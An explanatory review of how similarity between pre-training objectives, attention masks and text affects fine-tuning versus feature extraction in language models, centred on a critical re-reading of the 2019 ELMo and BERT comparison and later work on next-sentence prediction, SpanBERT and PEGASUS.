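# How similarity between pre-training and fine-tuning tasks affects transfer in language models

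## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the kinds of similarity between them

In natural language processing, transfer learning means training a model on one task and then adapting it to another. The first stage, called pre-training, usually uses a generic task that needs no human labels, such as predicting missing words across billions of words of books and web pages. The second task, called the downstream task, is the one people want the model to do, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the model on the downstream task, updating all or most of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it).

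Transfer should work better when the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks are similar. But tasks can be similar in several ways, and two tasks that match closely in one way may not match at all in another.

The question matters in practice because small fine-tuned models are still widely used behind large chat systems. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) write that encoders, which turn text into vectors rather than generating it, are now used, for example, to find documents for a chat system to answer from, filter training text for quality, and score outputs during reinforcement learning. They note that fine-tuned encoders often match much larger generative models on well-defined tasks at a fraction of the cost.

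### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model of the same name with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The smaller version of BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and its 12 layers then revise the vector at every position. The vector a layer produces at a position is called the hidden state at that position.

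Positions exchange information through attention. In the transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed and that BERT follows, each layer computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output at the position is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, the whole step is

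$$\mathrm{Attn} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V .$$

$M$ is the attention mask, which determines the positions each token can attend to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it as a matrix added to the attention scores. An entry of zero leaves a score unchanged, and an entry of minus infinity makes the corresponding attention weight exactly zero.

Take the sentence "The bank eroded slowly", with one token per word.

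| Token | Causal mask: may draw on | Bidirectional mask: may draw on |
|---|---|---|
| The | The | all four |
| bank | The, bank | all four |
| eroded | The, bank, eroded | all four |
| slowly | all four | all four |

Suppose the scores for the query at "bank" are 1, 2, 3 and 1 against the four keys. Under the bidirectional mask, the weights are about 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08, so most of the weight is on "eroded". The causal mask removes the last two scores, and the remaining weights become about 0.27 and 0.73. The hidden state at "bank" then lacks the information needed to tell whether the word means a riverside or a lender. No later layer can add that information at that position, because every layer uses the same mask.

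### The pre-training objectives

Causal language modelling (CLM) goes with the causal mask: the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write the loss for a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

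In the example, the model has to predict "bank" from "The", "eroded" from "The bank", and so on. If it gives "eroded" a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. The causal mask is essential because the hidden state at "bank" is used to predict "eroded", and with a bidirectional mask the model could copy the answer from the next position.

Masked language modelling (MLM) avoids the copying differently, by hiding some tokens behind a placeholder and predicting them from the text on both sides. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of hidden positions and $x_{\mathcal{M}}$ for the text with placeholders in those positions,

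$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\mathcal{M}}).$$

When MLM hides "eroded", the model must predict it from both "The bank" and "slowly". Only the hidden tokens count towards the loss, so the masking ratio (the share of tokens hidden) determines how many predictions the model makes per text and how much context it has for making them. Here, an encoder is a model pre-trained with MLM and a bidirectional mask, and a decoder is one pre-trained with CLM and a causal mask.

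BERT is pre-trained to predict 15% of its input tokens, most of which are replaced with a placeholder, [MASK]. The placeholder never appears in downstream tasks, which Devlin and colleagues saw as a mismatch between pre-training and fine-tuning. To reduce it, they used the placeholder in only 80% of the chosen positions, put a random token in 10%, and left the original token in the remaining 10%. Dukić (2025), in *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, calls this sort of gap a "pre-train–fine-tune discrepancy".

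BERT is also pre-trained on next-sentence prediction, an objective that uses pairs of text passages. The model receives two passages as one input and predicts whether the second follows the first in the source. Half the time it does, and half the time it is a random passage from elsewhere. The model makes this prediction from the hidden state of a special classification token at the start of the input. The task turned out to be easy, with accuracy reaching 97–98% by the end of pre-training.

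### From pre-trained model to downstream task

All of these objectives need an output head, a small final layer that converts hidden states into scores. For MLM and CLM, the head gives one score per vocabulary entry. For a downstream task, engineers replace this head with a new one that gives one score per label. For a two-label task on the smaller BERT, the new head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million pre-trained ones.

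A head that labels each token, as in named entity recognition, takes each hidden state as input separately. A head that labels a whole text needs a single vector, which pooling produces from the hidden states. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compares the usual pooling methods, which are taking the classification token's hidden state, averaging all the hidden states, and taking the largest value in each dimension, and uses averaging by default.

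Fine-tuning updates all the weights, both pre-trained and new. Feature extraction, or freezing, keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and trains only a new model on the pre-trained model's outputs. This new model is often much bigger than a fine-tuning head because it is the only part that adapts to the task.

Tasks about pairs of texts also involve a choice between a cross-encoder and a bi-encoder. A cross-encoder takes both texts in one input, so each token can draw on every token of the other text, but it needs a new run for every pair. A bi-encoder turns each text into its own vector and compares the vectors afterwards. Reimers and Gurevych calculate that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes a cross-encoder 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on one of the graphics processors of the day, whereas a bi-encoder needs 10,000 runs and about five seconds. Search over large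 collections therefore depends on bi-encoders, at least for the first pass.

Bi-encoders for search usually learn from a contrastive loss, which pulls a query towards a document that answers it and away from documents that do not. Gao and Callan (2021), in *Condenser*, give it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s_{+}}}{e^{s_{+}} + \sum_{l} e^{s_{l}}},$$

where $s_{+}$ is the similarity between the query's vector and the right document's, and $s_{l}$ the similarity between the query's vector and that of the $l$-th wrong document. If the right document scores 2 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss 0.41. In form this is the same sort of loss as in CLM, a choice of one item among many, except that the items are documents and the choice rests entirely on single vectors.

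Most of the evidence comes as scores on three benchmarks:

- GLUE measures how well a model, usually after fine-tuning on each task, makes judgements about English sentences and sentence pairs, such as sentiment, paraphrase and whether one sentence implies another.
- BEIR, from Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, measures search on 18 datasets that the model has not trained on. Its metric, nDCG@10, rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten results.
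- MTEB measures how useful a model's text vectors are across many uses, clustering and search among them. *MTEB* (2022) began with eight kinds of task, and Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MMTEB*, extended the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.

### One claim about two quantities

*To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) gave the subject its present form by reporting that the relative performance of fine-tuning and feature extraction depends on how similar the pre-training and downstream tasks are. The paper related this result to earlier work by Mou and colleagues on language and Yosinski and colleagues on images, which had found that features transfer better between similar tasks. The earlier work measured how well features transfer, while the 2019 paper compared the performance of two transfer methods.

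The earlier work is about the downstream score itself: of several pre-trained models, which does best on the task? The 2019 claim is about the tuning gain,

$$\Delta = S_{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_{\text{frozen}},$$

the difference between two scores of the same pre-trained model on the same task. A model that scores 90 frozen and 91 fine-tuned has a gain of 1. Another that goes from 70 to 85 has a gain of 15 and is still the worse model. There is even a fair argument that similarity ought to shrink the gain, because a closely matched model might already supply what the task needs while frozen and leave fine-tuning little to add. The 2019 claim goes the other way, so evidence that similar tasks give higher scores does not support it by itself.

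The gain is also more sensitive than the score to experimental choices. Devlin and colleagues tested BERT on finding names in news text, where the fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 96.4 (a score out of 100 that balances missed names against false ones). They then froze the pre-trained model and trained the same small network on different parts of its output. Using only the input embeddings gave 91.0, the last layer gave 94.9, and the last four layers joined together gave 96.1. The tuning gain is therefore 5.4, 1.5 or 0.3, even though the model, the task and the similarity between pre-training and task are the same in each case. Part of any reported gain depends on how carefully the experimenters built the frozen baseline.

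### Four things that can match

The claim that similarity improves transfer can be tested only if similarity is defined independently of transfer scores. Otherwise, any pair of tasks that transferred well would count as similar. Four features of pre-training can each match or differ from the downstream task.

The objective matches when the downstream loss rewards something close to what the pre-training loss rewarded. The match is a matter of degree, even within MLM. Park and colleagues found that a low masking ratio suits classification and a high one suits retrieval, although both models were pre-trained to fill in hidden words.

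The attention mask matches when the downstream model allows the same flow of information as the pre-trained one. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the objective, because CLM uses a causal mask. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models with tightly controlled data and architecture, but switching from CLM to MLM still changes both the objective and the mask, so either could explain a gap in scores between two such models.

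The attention mask limits which tokens a model can attend to, and the model learns where to attend within those limits. BERT's mask lets the classification token gather information from the whole text in every layer. According to Gao and Callan, who draw on an earlier analysis of BERT's attention, this token behaves like any other through most of the middle layers and attends broadly only at the end. A bi-encoder that takes its vector from this token needs it to gather information in every layer. Gao and Callan call the missing property structural readiness, meaning attention that already routes information as the downstream task needs. They argue that without it, many fine-tuning updates go into rerouting attention rather than learning the task.

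The most familiar kind of similarity is between the texts used in pre-training and fine-tuning. BERT learned from about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and a downstream task may use quite different language. Peters and colleagues measured this difference by comparing word frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from BERT's training text was 0.21 for transcribed telephone calls and 0.09 for fiction.

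Ordinary tasks can match pre-training in some of these ways but not in others. Wikipedia Section Distinction asks whether two sentences belong to the same section of an article. Gao and Callan consider it very close to next-sentence prediction, and the text is Wikipedia, so for BERT both the objective and the text match. But Gao and Callan, like Reimers and Gurevych, run the task with bi-encoders, which process each sentence without access to the other. In next-sentence prediction, BERT always had both sentences in one input, so the attention it learned does not match this setup.

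The STS Benchmark, a part of GLUE in which people have rated how close in meaning two sentences are, is nearly the reverse case. A cross-encoder takes the two sentences together, as in pre-training, but they come from captions, news and forums, and the model has to judge how similar their meanings are, not whether one follows the other. "She opened the letter" and "It was from her brother" could easily be consecutive sentences, but they mean different things. Peters and colleagues nevertheless treated next-sentence prediction and this kind of task as closely aligned, which is reasonable if what matters is relating two sentences to each other, but much less so if what matters is judging whether they mean the same thing.

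## Whether to tune or to freeze: the 2019 comparison of ELMo and BERT

The 2019 claim built on two earlier experiments, in which networks learned one labelled task and then moved to another. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. Freezing seven copied layers lowered accuracy by about 8 points, compared with a network trained only on the target half, when the classes were divided at random and both halves included some cats and dogs. The drop was about 25 points when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones.

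Part of the accuracy lost by freezing has nothing to do with similarity. When Yosinski and colleagues reused layers for the same classes and froze them, accuracy still fell if they cut the network in the middle, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and the new upper layers could not relearn the fit. Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss. When at least five layers were copied from the other half of the classes, fine-tuning left the network about 2 points more accurate than one trained on the target half alone. With seven layers copied between similar halves, fine-tuning was roughly 10 points more accurate than freezing. The comparison of man-made and natural classes used only frozen layers, so its gain from fine-tuning is unknown, but a frozen network that is 25 points down has more accuracy to recover.

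Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016), in *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, ran similar experiments on text. They trained one network to classify sentiment on 550,000 film-review examples, then transferred it either to a smaller set of film reviews or to sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a place or a number. They trained another on entailment (whether one sentence implies another) with 550,000 sentence pairs, then transferred it either to a smaller entailment dataset or to the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. The tuning gains below are their fine-tuned scores minus their frozen scores.

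| Transfer | No transfer | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment to sentiment | 75.1 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 2.6 |
| Sentiment to question type | 90.8 | 55.6 | 90.4 | 34.8 |
| Entailment to entailment | 70.9 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Entailment to paraphrase | 69.0 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 2.4 |

The fine-tuned scores support the idea that similar tasks transfer better. Transfer added about 6 points when the task stayed the same and nothing when it changed. The gains from fine-tuning over freezing don't follow this pattern. The largest by far was on a dissimilar task, question classification, because the frozen network did so badly there. It did badly partly because Mou and colleagues trained only a new output layer on top of the frozen ones.

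### Two models and seven datasets

Peters and colleagues compared freezing and fine-tuning in ELMo and the smaller BERT, which were then among the best models available. ELMo, a 2018 model, joins two language models, one that predicts each word from the words before it and one that predicts it from the words after it. ELMo is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes tokens in order and carries a running state forward. It has no attention, so information about one word reaches a distant word only through the states in between.

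The tasks were entity recognition in news text (CoNLL 2003), sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), and five sentence-pair datasets. MNLI and SICK-E test inference, also called entailment. MRPC tests paraphrase, and SICK-R and STS-B test how well a model rates the similarity of two sentences.

For feature extraction, the experimenters learned a weighted average of all the pre-trained layers and fed it into a large new model. This model was a two-layer LSTM for entity recognition, an attention-based classifier for sentiment, and, for sentence pairs, ESIM, a network that aligns the words of the two sentences before comparing them. ELMo processed the two sentences of a pair separately, while BERT processed them as a single input, as in its pre-training.

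For fine-tuning, Peters and colleagues added as little as possible to each model. They gave BERT a single output layer on its classification token. For ELMo, they applied max pooling to the hidden states (taking the largest value in each dimension) and then added an output layer. On sentence pairs, ELMo also needed a step they call bi-attention, which adds no weights and lets every word of one sentence attend to every word of the other.

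For each experiment, Peters and colleagues searched over learning rate, dropout, weight decay and training length on development data, then scored the best combination on test data. Fine-tuning ELMo took extra work. They report in the appendix that it worked better when each layer's learning rate was 0.4 times that of the layer above, and that on two tasks it also helped to unfreeze the layers one at a time, from the top down.

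| Dataset | ELMo frozen | ELMo tuned | ELMo gain | BERT frozen | BERT tuned | BERT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 (entities) | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 0.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.8 | 91.2 | −0.6 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 0.5 |
| MNLI (inference) | 79.6 | 76.4 | −3.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 0.0 |
| SICK-E (inference) | 86.3 | 83.3 | −3.0 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 1.0 |
| SICK-R (similarity) | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 | 86.4 | 88.7 | 2.3 |
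| MRPC (paraphrase) | 76.0 | 74.7 | −1.3 | 78.1 | 84.8 | 6.7 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 75.9 | 75.5 | −0.4 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 4.2 |

Entity recognition scores are F1, scores on the two similarity datasets are correlations with human ratings (times 100), and the rest are accuracies. For ELMo on SICK-E, Peters and colleagues report a difference of −3.3, but their two scores differ by 3.0, so one of the three numbers is a misprint.

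Freezing and fine-tuning give similar results on entity recognition and sentiment. On all five sentence-pair datasets, ELMo does better frozen, by about 3 points on three of them. BERT does at least as well fine-tuned as frozen on all five, and much better on MRPC and STS-B.

Peters and colleagues attributed this to similarity between tasks. BERT's pre-training included next-sentence prediction, which they considered closely aligned with judging how similar two sentences are. ELMo was pre-trained to predict words, which is far from any sentence-pair task. As evidence, they cited Skip-thoughts, an older model trained to reconstruct the sentences before and after a given one. With its weights frozen, Skip-thoughts scored 86.6 on SICK-R, slightly above frozen ELMo, but was 17 points behind it on MNLI. They also cited computer vision work in which fine-tuning usually beat freezing for transfer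 between classification tasks but helped less on more distant tasks.

"To Tune or Not to Tune?" (2019) recommends freezing ELMo and fine-tuning BERT for sentence-pair tasks, and using either method for other tasks. It also recommends adding many new task-specific weights to a frozen model and as few as possible to a fine-tuned one.

### How solid the numbers are

MRPC has about 1,700 test pairs. At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the difference between two scores is roughly 1.4 points if their errors are independent. ELMo's difference of −1.3 on MRPC could easily be chance, while BERT's 6.7 could not. SICK has 4,906 test pairs, and the corresponding standard error is about 0.7. BERT's difference of 1.0 on SICK-E is therefore marginal, while ELMo's −3.0 is too large to attribute to sampling error. These estimates don't include variation between training runs, which Peters and colleagues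 report only for entity recognition, where the standard deviation over five runs was about 0.2.

A bigger problem with the BERT comparison is that, except on SICK, the fine-tuned scores come from BERT's developers and only the frozen scores come from the new experiments. The largest gains in the table are therefore differences between the results of two research groups, which used separate code and searched separately for good settings.

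MRPC gives some idea of how much this could matter. Frozen BERT scored 83.3 on the development data and 78.1 on the test data, a fall of 5.2 points. BERT's developers reported 86.7 on development data for the fine-tuned model, which fell by only 1.9 points on the test data. On development data, then, fine-tuning gains 3.4 points, about half the published gain. The long search for good frozen settings may have fitted the small development set too closely. Frozen BERT also fell by 5.2 points on STS-B, but fine-tuned ELMo fell by 4.7 there, so that development set was probably easier than the test set.

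None of this makes BERT's gains on these datasets disappear. It does make their size a poor thing to build a theory on.

### Attention between the sentences

Peters and colleagues noted that LSTMs and transformers differ in how easily they relate two sentences, and that this difference might produce the pattern even if task similarity had no effect. To investigate, they fine-tuned ELMo on sentence pairs with and without the bi-attention step, and scored both versions on development data.

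| Fine-tuned ELMo | SICK-E | SICK-R | STS-B | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With bi-attention | 83.8 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 77.0 |
| Without | 70.9 | 51.8 | 38.5 | 72.3 |

On STS-B the attention step adds 41.7 points, about ten times BERT's tuning gain on the same dataset. Both rows use the same ELMo pre-training objective and the same number of weights. An architectural choice that doesn't change the similarity between tasks can therefore have a much larger effect than the one similarity is supposed to explain. The result also suggests that ELMo does better frozen because its frozen features go into ESIM, a network built for comparing sentences, while the fine-tuned version has only one attention step to make up for what an LSTM lacks.

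For BERT the corresponding test compared frozen features from a joint input with features from each sentence on its own.

| Frozen BERT | SICK-E | SICK-R | STS-B | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences in one input | 85.5 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 83.3 |
| Each sentence separately | 81.2 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 81.4 |

Peters and colleagues concluded that BERT's representations encode relations between sentences and therefore suit pair tasks particularly well. The joint input helps on three of the four datasets. But it helps most on SICK-E, an inference task where fine-tuning gained only 1 point, and it makes no difference on SICK-R, where fine-tuning gained 2.3. If BERT's gains from fine-tuning came from learned relations between sentences, the joint input and fine-tuning should both have large effects on the same datasets.

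### The effect of extra weights

Another possible cause is the number of new weights. Peters and colleagues varied what they put on top of the pre-trained ELMo model for entity recognition. Some versions included a CRF, an output layer that scores a whole sequence of labels together.

| ELMo on entity recognition (development data) | F1 |
|---|---|
| Frozen, LSTM and CRF on top | 95.5 |
| Frozen, CRF only | 91.9 |
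| Fine-tuned, CRF, gradual unfreezing | 95.5 |
| Fine-tuned, LSTM and CRF, gradual unfreezing | 95.2 |
| Fine-tuned, CRF, no gradual unfreezing | 95.1 |

When the fine-tuned and frozen models each use their best setup, the gain from fine-tuning is zero. When both use only a CRF, the gain is 3.6. When the fine-tuned model is trained without its unfreezing schedule and the frozen model keeps its LSTM, the gain is −0.4. The choice of setup can therefore shift the gain by 4 points, more than the largest ELMo effect in the main results.

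In the published workshop version, Peters and colleagues add that fine-tuning adjusts more weights than feature extraction does, so a lack of flexibility cannot explain why fine-tuning does worse on dissimilar tasks. This is correct, but the more likely cause seems to be that ELMo was difficult to fine-tune at all and needed special schedules and learning rates, which is a problem of optimisation rather than similarity.

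### Similarity of the text

Peters and colleagues measured the similarity of text but relied on judgment for other kinds of similarity. They trained and tested BERT separately on five of MNLI's genres, then compared the gain from tuning in each genre with that genre's Jensen–Shannon divergence from BERT's pre-training text.

| MNLI genre | Divergence | Frozen accuracy | Tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
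| Telephone calls | 0.21 | 84.4 | −1.1 |
| Government | 0.18 | 86.7 | −0.2 |
| Travel | 0.14 | 86.1 | −0.6 |
| *Slate* magazine | 0.09 | 80.9 | −0.6 |
| Fiction | 0.09 | 84.5 | 0.4 |

They found no significant correlation and concluded that the distance between texts does not seem to matter much, at least for this task. The correlation in these five rows is about −0.59, so the gain tends to be larger for text closer to BERT's pre-training data, as the similarity claim predicts. But with five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could detect only a very strong relationship. All five gains are also close to zero, between −1.1 and 0.4, which leaves little variation for any measure of similarity to explain.

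### What fine-tuning changes inside BERT

In their last analyses, Peters and colleagues probed each layer of BERT by averaging its hidden states into one vector per example and training a simple classifier on that vector. They did this before and after fine-tuning, on two single-sentence tasks (SST-2 and CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical) and two sentence-pair tasks (MRPC and STS-B).

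Fine-tuning improved probe performance at every layer. In the pre-trained model, the single-sentence probes kept improving up to the last layers, while the pair probes changed little after the fourth. "To Tune or Not to Tune?" suggests that fine-tuning may be particularly useful for pair tasks because the information they need is not concentrated near the top of the pre-trained model.

Peters and colleagues also estimated mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the label. It was near zero in the pre-trained model except on SST-2, and much higher after fine-tuning. On MRPC it rose gradually through the middle and last layers, and on the single-sentence tasks it rose sharply at the end. The estimator probably failed to detect some information in the pre-trained model, because a probe can only beat guessing if the vectors carry information about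 the label, and the CoLA probe kept improving from layer to layer on the same vectors. Earlier estimators gave values above zero in the same settings, though the team considered those estimators less reliable.

These results fit the opposite explanation at least as well. Fine-tuning may help BERT so much on MRPC and STS-B because next-sentence prediction is unlike judging similarity. If it had prepared BERT for that task, the pre-trained layers should already contain much of what MRPC and STS-B need. Instead, the pair probes stop improving early, and fine-tuning has to build up the rest. ELMo, the supposedly dissimilar case, does not show which explanation is right. Peters and colleagues present layer-by-layer results only for BERT but report similar trends for ELMo. Since fine-tuning raised BERT's scores on MRPC and STS-B but not ELMo's, a pattern that both models share cannot by itself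 explain the difference.

### Whether similarity explains the gains

The explanation depends on ranking task pairs by similarity, which Peters and colleagues did by judgement. They offered no measure that would have let someone else produce the same ranking before seeing the scores. Part of their evidence that next-sentence prediction resembles similarity rating is that Skip-thoughts transfers well to similarity rating, which is circular because similarity is meant to explain transfer.

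It would have been just as reasonable to judge similarity by the purpose of next-sentence prediction. According to *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), BERT's developers designed it to help with tasks like inference, which require reasoning about how two sentences relate. Someone ranking tasks by that purpose would have expected BERT's largest gains on MNLI and SICK-E, but the actual gains were 0.0 and 1.0.

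The best evidence for this explanation comes from the SICK dataset, where people labelled the same sentence pairs for both inference and similarity. BERT gained 1.0 on inference and 2.3 on similarity, as the explanation predicts. But the inference score is an accuracy and the similarity score is a correlation, so the 1.3-point difference between the gains does not mean much.

BERT's gains also tend to be larger on tasks with less labelled data. MNLI has about 392,000 training examples and a gain of 0.0, and SST-2 has 67,000 and a gain of 0.5. The four remaining sentence-pair tasks have fewer than 6,000 each and gains between 1.0 and 6.7, with the largest on MRPC, the smallest dataset. This could be because feature extraction has to train a large new network from scratch on a few thousand examples, while fine-tuning BERT adds only a thin output layer. ELMo's gains do not follow dataset size,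 so dataset size cannot fully explain the results for both models, but it explains BERT's about as well as similarity does.

The comparison also covers only two models, ELMo and BERT, which differ in objective, architecture, depth and the way they process sentence pairs. Using seven datasets does not help separate the effects of these differences, because every dataset compares the same two models. A proper test would hold the architecture fixed and change only the objective, for example by pre-training BERT with and without next-sentence prediction, then freezing and fine-tuning each version.

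### Next-sentence prediction after RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues soon ran half of that test. They re-trained BERT under several conditions, then scaled up the best recipe as RoBERTa. One version kept next-sentence prediction and its two-segment input format, while another dropped the objective and filled each input with continuous text from a single document. Without next-sentence prediction, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 84.7 on MNLI and from 64.2 to 65.6 on RACE, a set of school reading exams. Sentiment accuracy was about level, at 92.7 without the objective and 92.9 with it.

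BERT's developers had found, in contrast, that removing next-sentence prediction clearly hurt performance on inference and question answering. Liu and colleagues suspect that the original experiment removed the objective but kept the input split into segments. Even in that experiment, accuracy on MRPC, the task where the 2019 comparison shows its largest gain, fell only from 86.7 to 86.5 without next-sentence prediction.

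The RoBERTa comparison did not include MRPC or STS-B. The finished RoBERTa model, which was trained without next-sentence prediction, scored 90.9 on MRPC and 92.4 on STS-B, compared with 88.0 and 90.0 for the large BERT. It was also trained far more and on about ten times as much text, so these scores show only that a model can do very well on similarity tasks without next-sentence prediction.

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020), in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, ran a more direct test by pre-training one BERT-sized model on 10 billion tokens with masked language modelling alone and another with next-sentence prediction added. After fine-tuning, the added objective lowered STS-B from 84.9 to 84.0 and MRPC from 86.9 to 85.4 in single runs. Over five runs, it lowered the average GLUE score from 78.1 to 77.5, a small but statistically significant loss.

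They also trained a third version, with the split inputs but without the next-sentence loss, to separate the effect of the objective from that of its input format. Splitting the input caused most of the harm, because half the time it cuts the available context in two. Given split inputs, the next-sentence loss helped on inference, mainly early in training, but not on the other tasks, which included STS-B and MRPC. This is nearly the reverse of the alignment the 2019 explanation assumes.

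One reason may be that next-sentence prediction is too easy. In *ALBERT* (2019), a model trained on it correctly judged the order of two consecutive segments only 52.0% of the time, about the same as a model with no sentence-level training. The paper concludes that next-sentence prediction teaches a model to notice a change of topic and little else. That skill is not much help on MRPC, where even the pairs that are not paraphrases often have the same subject. In one example from Mou and colleagues, both sentences are about the same company's earnings.

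However, all these later experiments report fine-tuned scores, not tuning gains. Next-sentence prediction could raise the tuning gain without changing the fine-tuned score if it makes the frozen features worse. None of these studies compared frozen models trained with and without next-sentence prediction, so this remains possible. But their results remove the main reason for believing the explanation, which was that next-sentence prediction makes BERT good at similarity tasks.

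### What survives

The practical findings have held up best. A frozen model with a large enough network on top can match a fine-tuned one on entity recognition and sentiment analysis. On sentence-pair tasks, whether freezing or fine-tuning works better depends on the pre-trained model, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

The evidence supports only a weaker form of this explanation. BERT is easier to fine-tune on sentence pairs than ELMo, and the bi-attention results suggest that this is largely because BERT can relate words across sentences. The comparison cannot show whether this advantage comes from the transformer's architecture or from attention patterns learned on joint inputs. Gao and Callan later tested learned attention directly, though in bi-encoders for search. The broader claim that the tuning gain rises with task similarity rests on one contrast between two models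 and a ranking of tasks by judgement. Some of the gains that can be calculated from the 2016 experiments support this claim, and others contradict it.

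## Similarity of the training objective

ELMo and BERT differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of the pre-training objective. Later researchers changed fewer things at once. Some altered the objective to look more like a downstream task, while others started from a pre-trained model and rewrote the downstream task to look more like the objective. Almost all reported only fine-tuned scores, not tuning gains.

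### Objectives designed for one task

In extractive question answering, a model marks the span of a passage that answers a question. The fine-tuned model usually has two small classifiers, one scoring each token as the start of the answer and the other as the end. BERT's pre-training hides scattered tokens, which makes longer names easy to fill in. For example, "Denver" is easy to guess when "Broncos" is visible beside it. *SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) changed BERT's objective in two ways to suit tasks that pick out spans of text.

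SpanBERT's pre-training hides runs of whole words. Their lengths vary at random up to ten words, with an average of 3.8, and the masking ratio stays at 15%. It also adds a span-boundary objective. If a hidden span runs from position $s$ to position $e$, the model must predict each of its tokens $x_i$ from the hidden states $h$ of the two visible tokens just outside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SBO}} = -\log p(x_i \mid h_{s-1}, h_{e+1}, r_{i-s+1}),$$

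where $r_{i-s+1}$ is a vector marking the token's place in the span. The aim is for the model to store the content of a span near its edges, because models that select spans usually represent each one by its end tokens.

SpanBERT also drops next-sentence prediction and the two-segment input. To isolate the effect of this change, Joshi and colleagues trained two large BERT models, one with the original format and one with single segments.

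| Task | Retrained BERT | Single-segment BERT | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (question answering) | 85.9 | 86.6 | 88.7 |
| Five other question-answering sets | 78.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| OntoNotes (coreference) | 78.3 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| TACRED (relations between entities) | 67.5 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| GLUE average | 81.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 |

The new objective accounts for the difference between the last two columns, which is about 2 points on question answering and less than 1 on relations and coreference (grouping the phrases in a text that refer to the same thing). The GLUE gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence of broader improvement, because about 0.8 of it comes from RTE, a small inference dataset, and another part comes from QNLI, which is built from SQuAD questions. On the other six tasks, every change is below 1 point.

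In SpanBERT's ablations, run on development data with shorter pre-training, hiding spans instead of scattered tokens raised SQuAD 2.0 from 83.8 to 85.4 but lowered coreference from 77.7 to 76.4. Adding the boundary objective to span masking then raised coreference from 76.3 to 79.0 and barely changed SQuAD 2.0, from 86.7 to 86.8. The coreference model represents a phrase partly by the hidden states at its two ends, so the boundary objective helped most on the task that uses those states most directly. Hiding named entities or noun phrases, which are closer to the phrases that answer questions, gave 84.8 and 85.0 on SQuAD 2.0, slightly less than hiding random spans.

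In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) hypothesized that a pre-training objective closer to the downstream task should make fine-tuning better and faster. Their downstream task was summarization, and their model was a transformer with one part that processes the document and another that generates text. In pre-training, they removed about 30% of a document's sentences and trained the model to generate them as a single passage from the remaining text. To make this passage resemble a summary, they removed the sentences that shared the most words with the rest of the document.

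The scores below are ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of adjacent words a generated summary shares with a human one.

| Pre-training objective | XSum (news) | CNN/DailyMail (news) | WikiHow (instructions) | Reddit TIFU (stories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.83 | 15.03 | 10.53 | 1.94 |
| MLM only | 14.48 | 17.34 | 13.19 | 3.96 |
| Generating random sentences | 16.23 | 18.91 | 15.47 | 6.01 |
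| Generating important sentences | 16.58 | 18.81 | 15.64 | 6.09 |

Pre-training a model to generate sentences beats MLM by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four datasets. Choosing summary-like sentences instead of random ones changes the score by between −0.1 and 0.35, so the resemblance to a summary contributes very little. The MLM model was also at a disadvantage because its pre-training covered only the encoder, whose weights were reused for the decoder. The comparison therefore mostly shows that a model that must generate text benefits from having generated text in pre-training.

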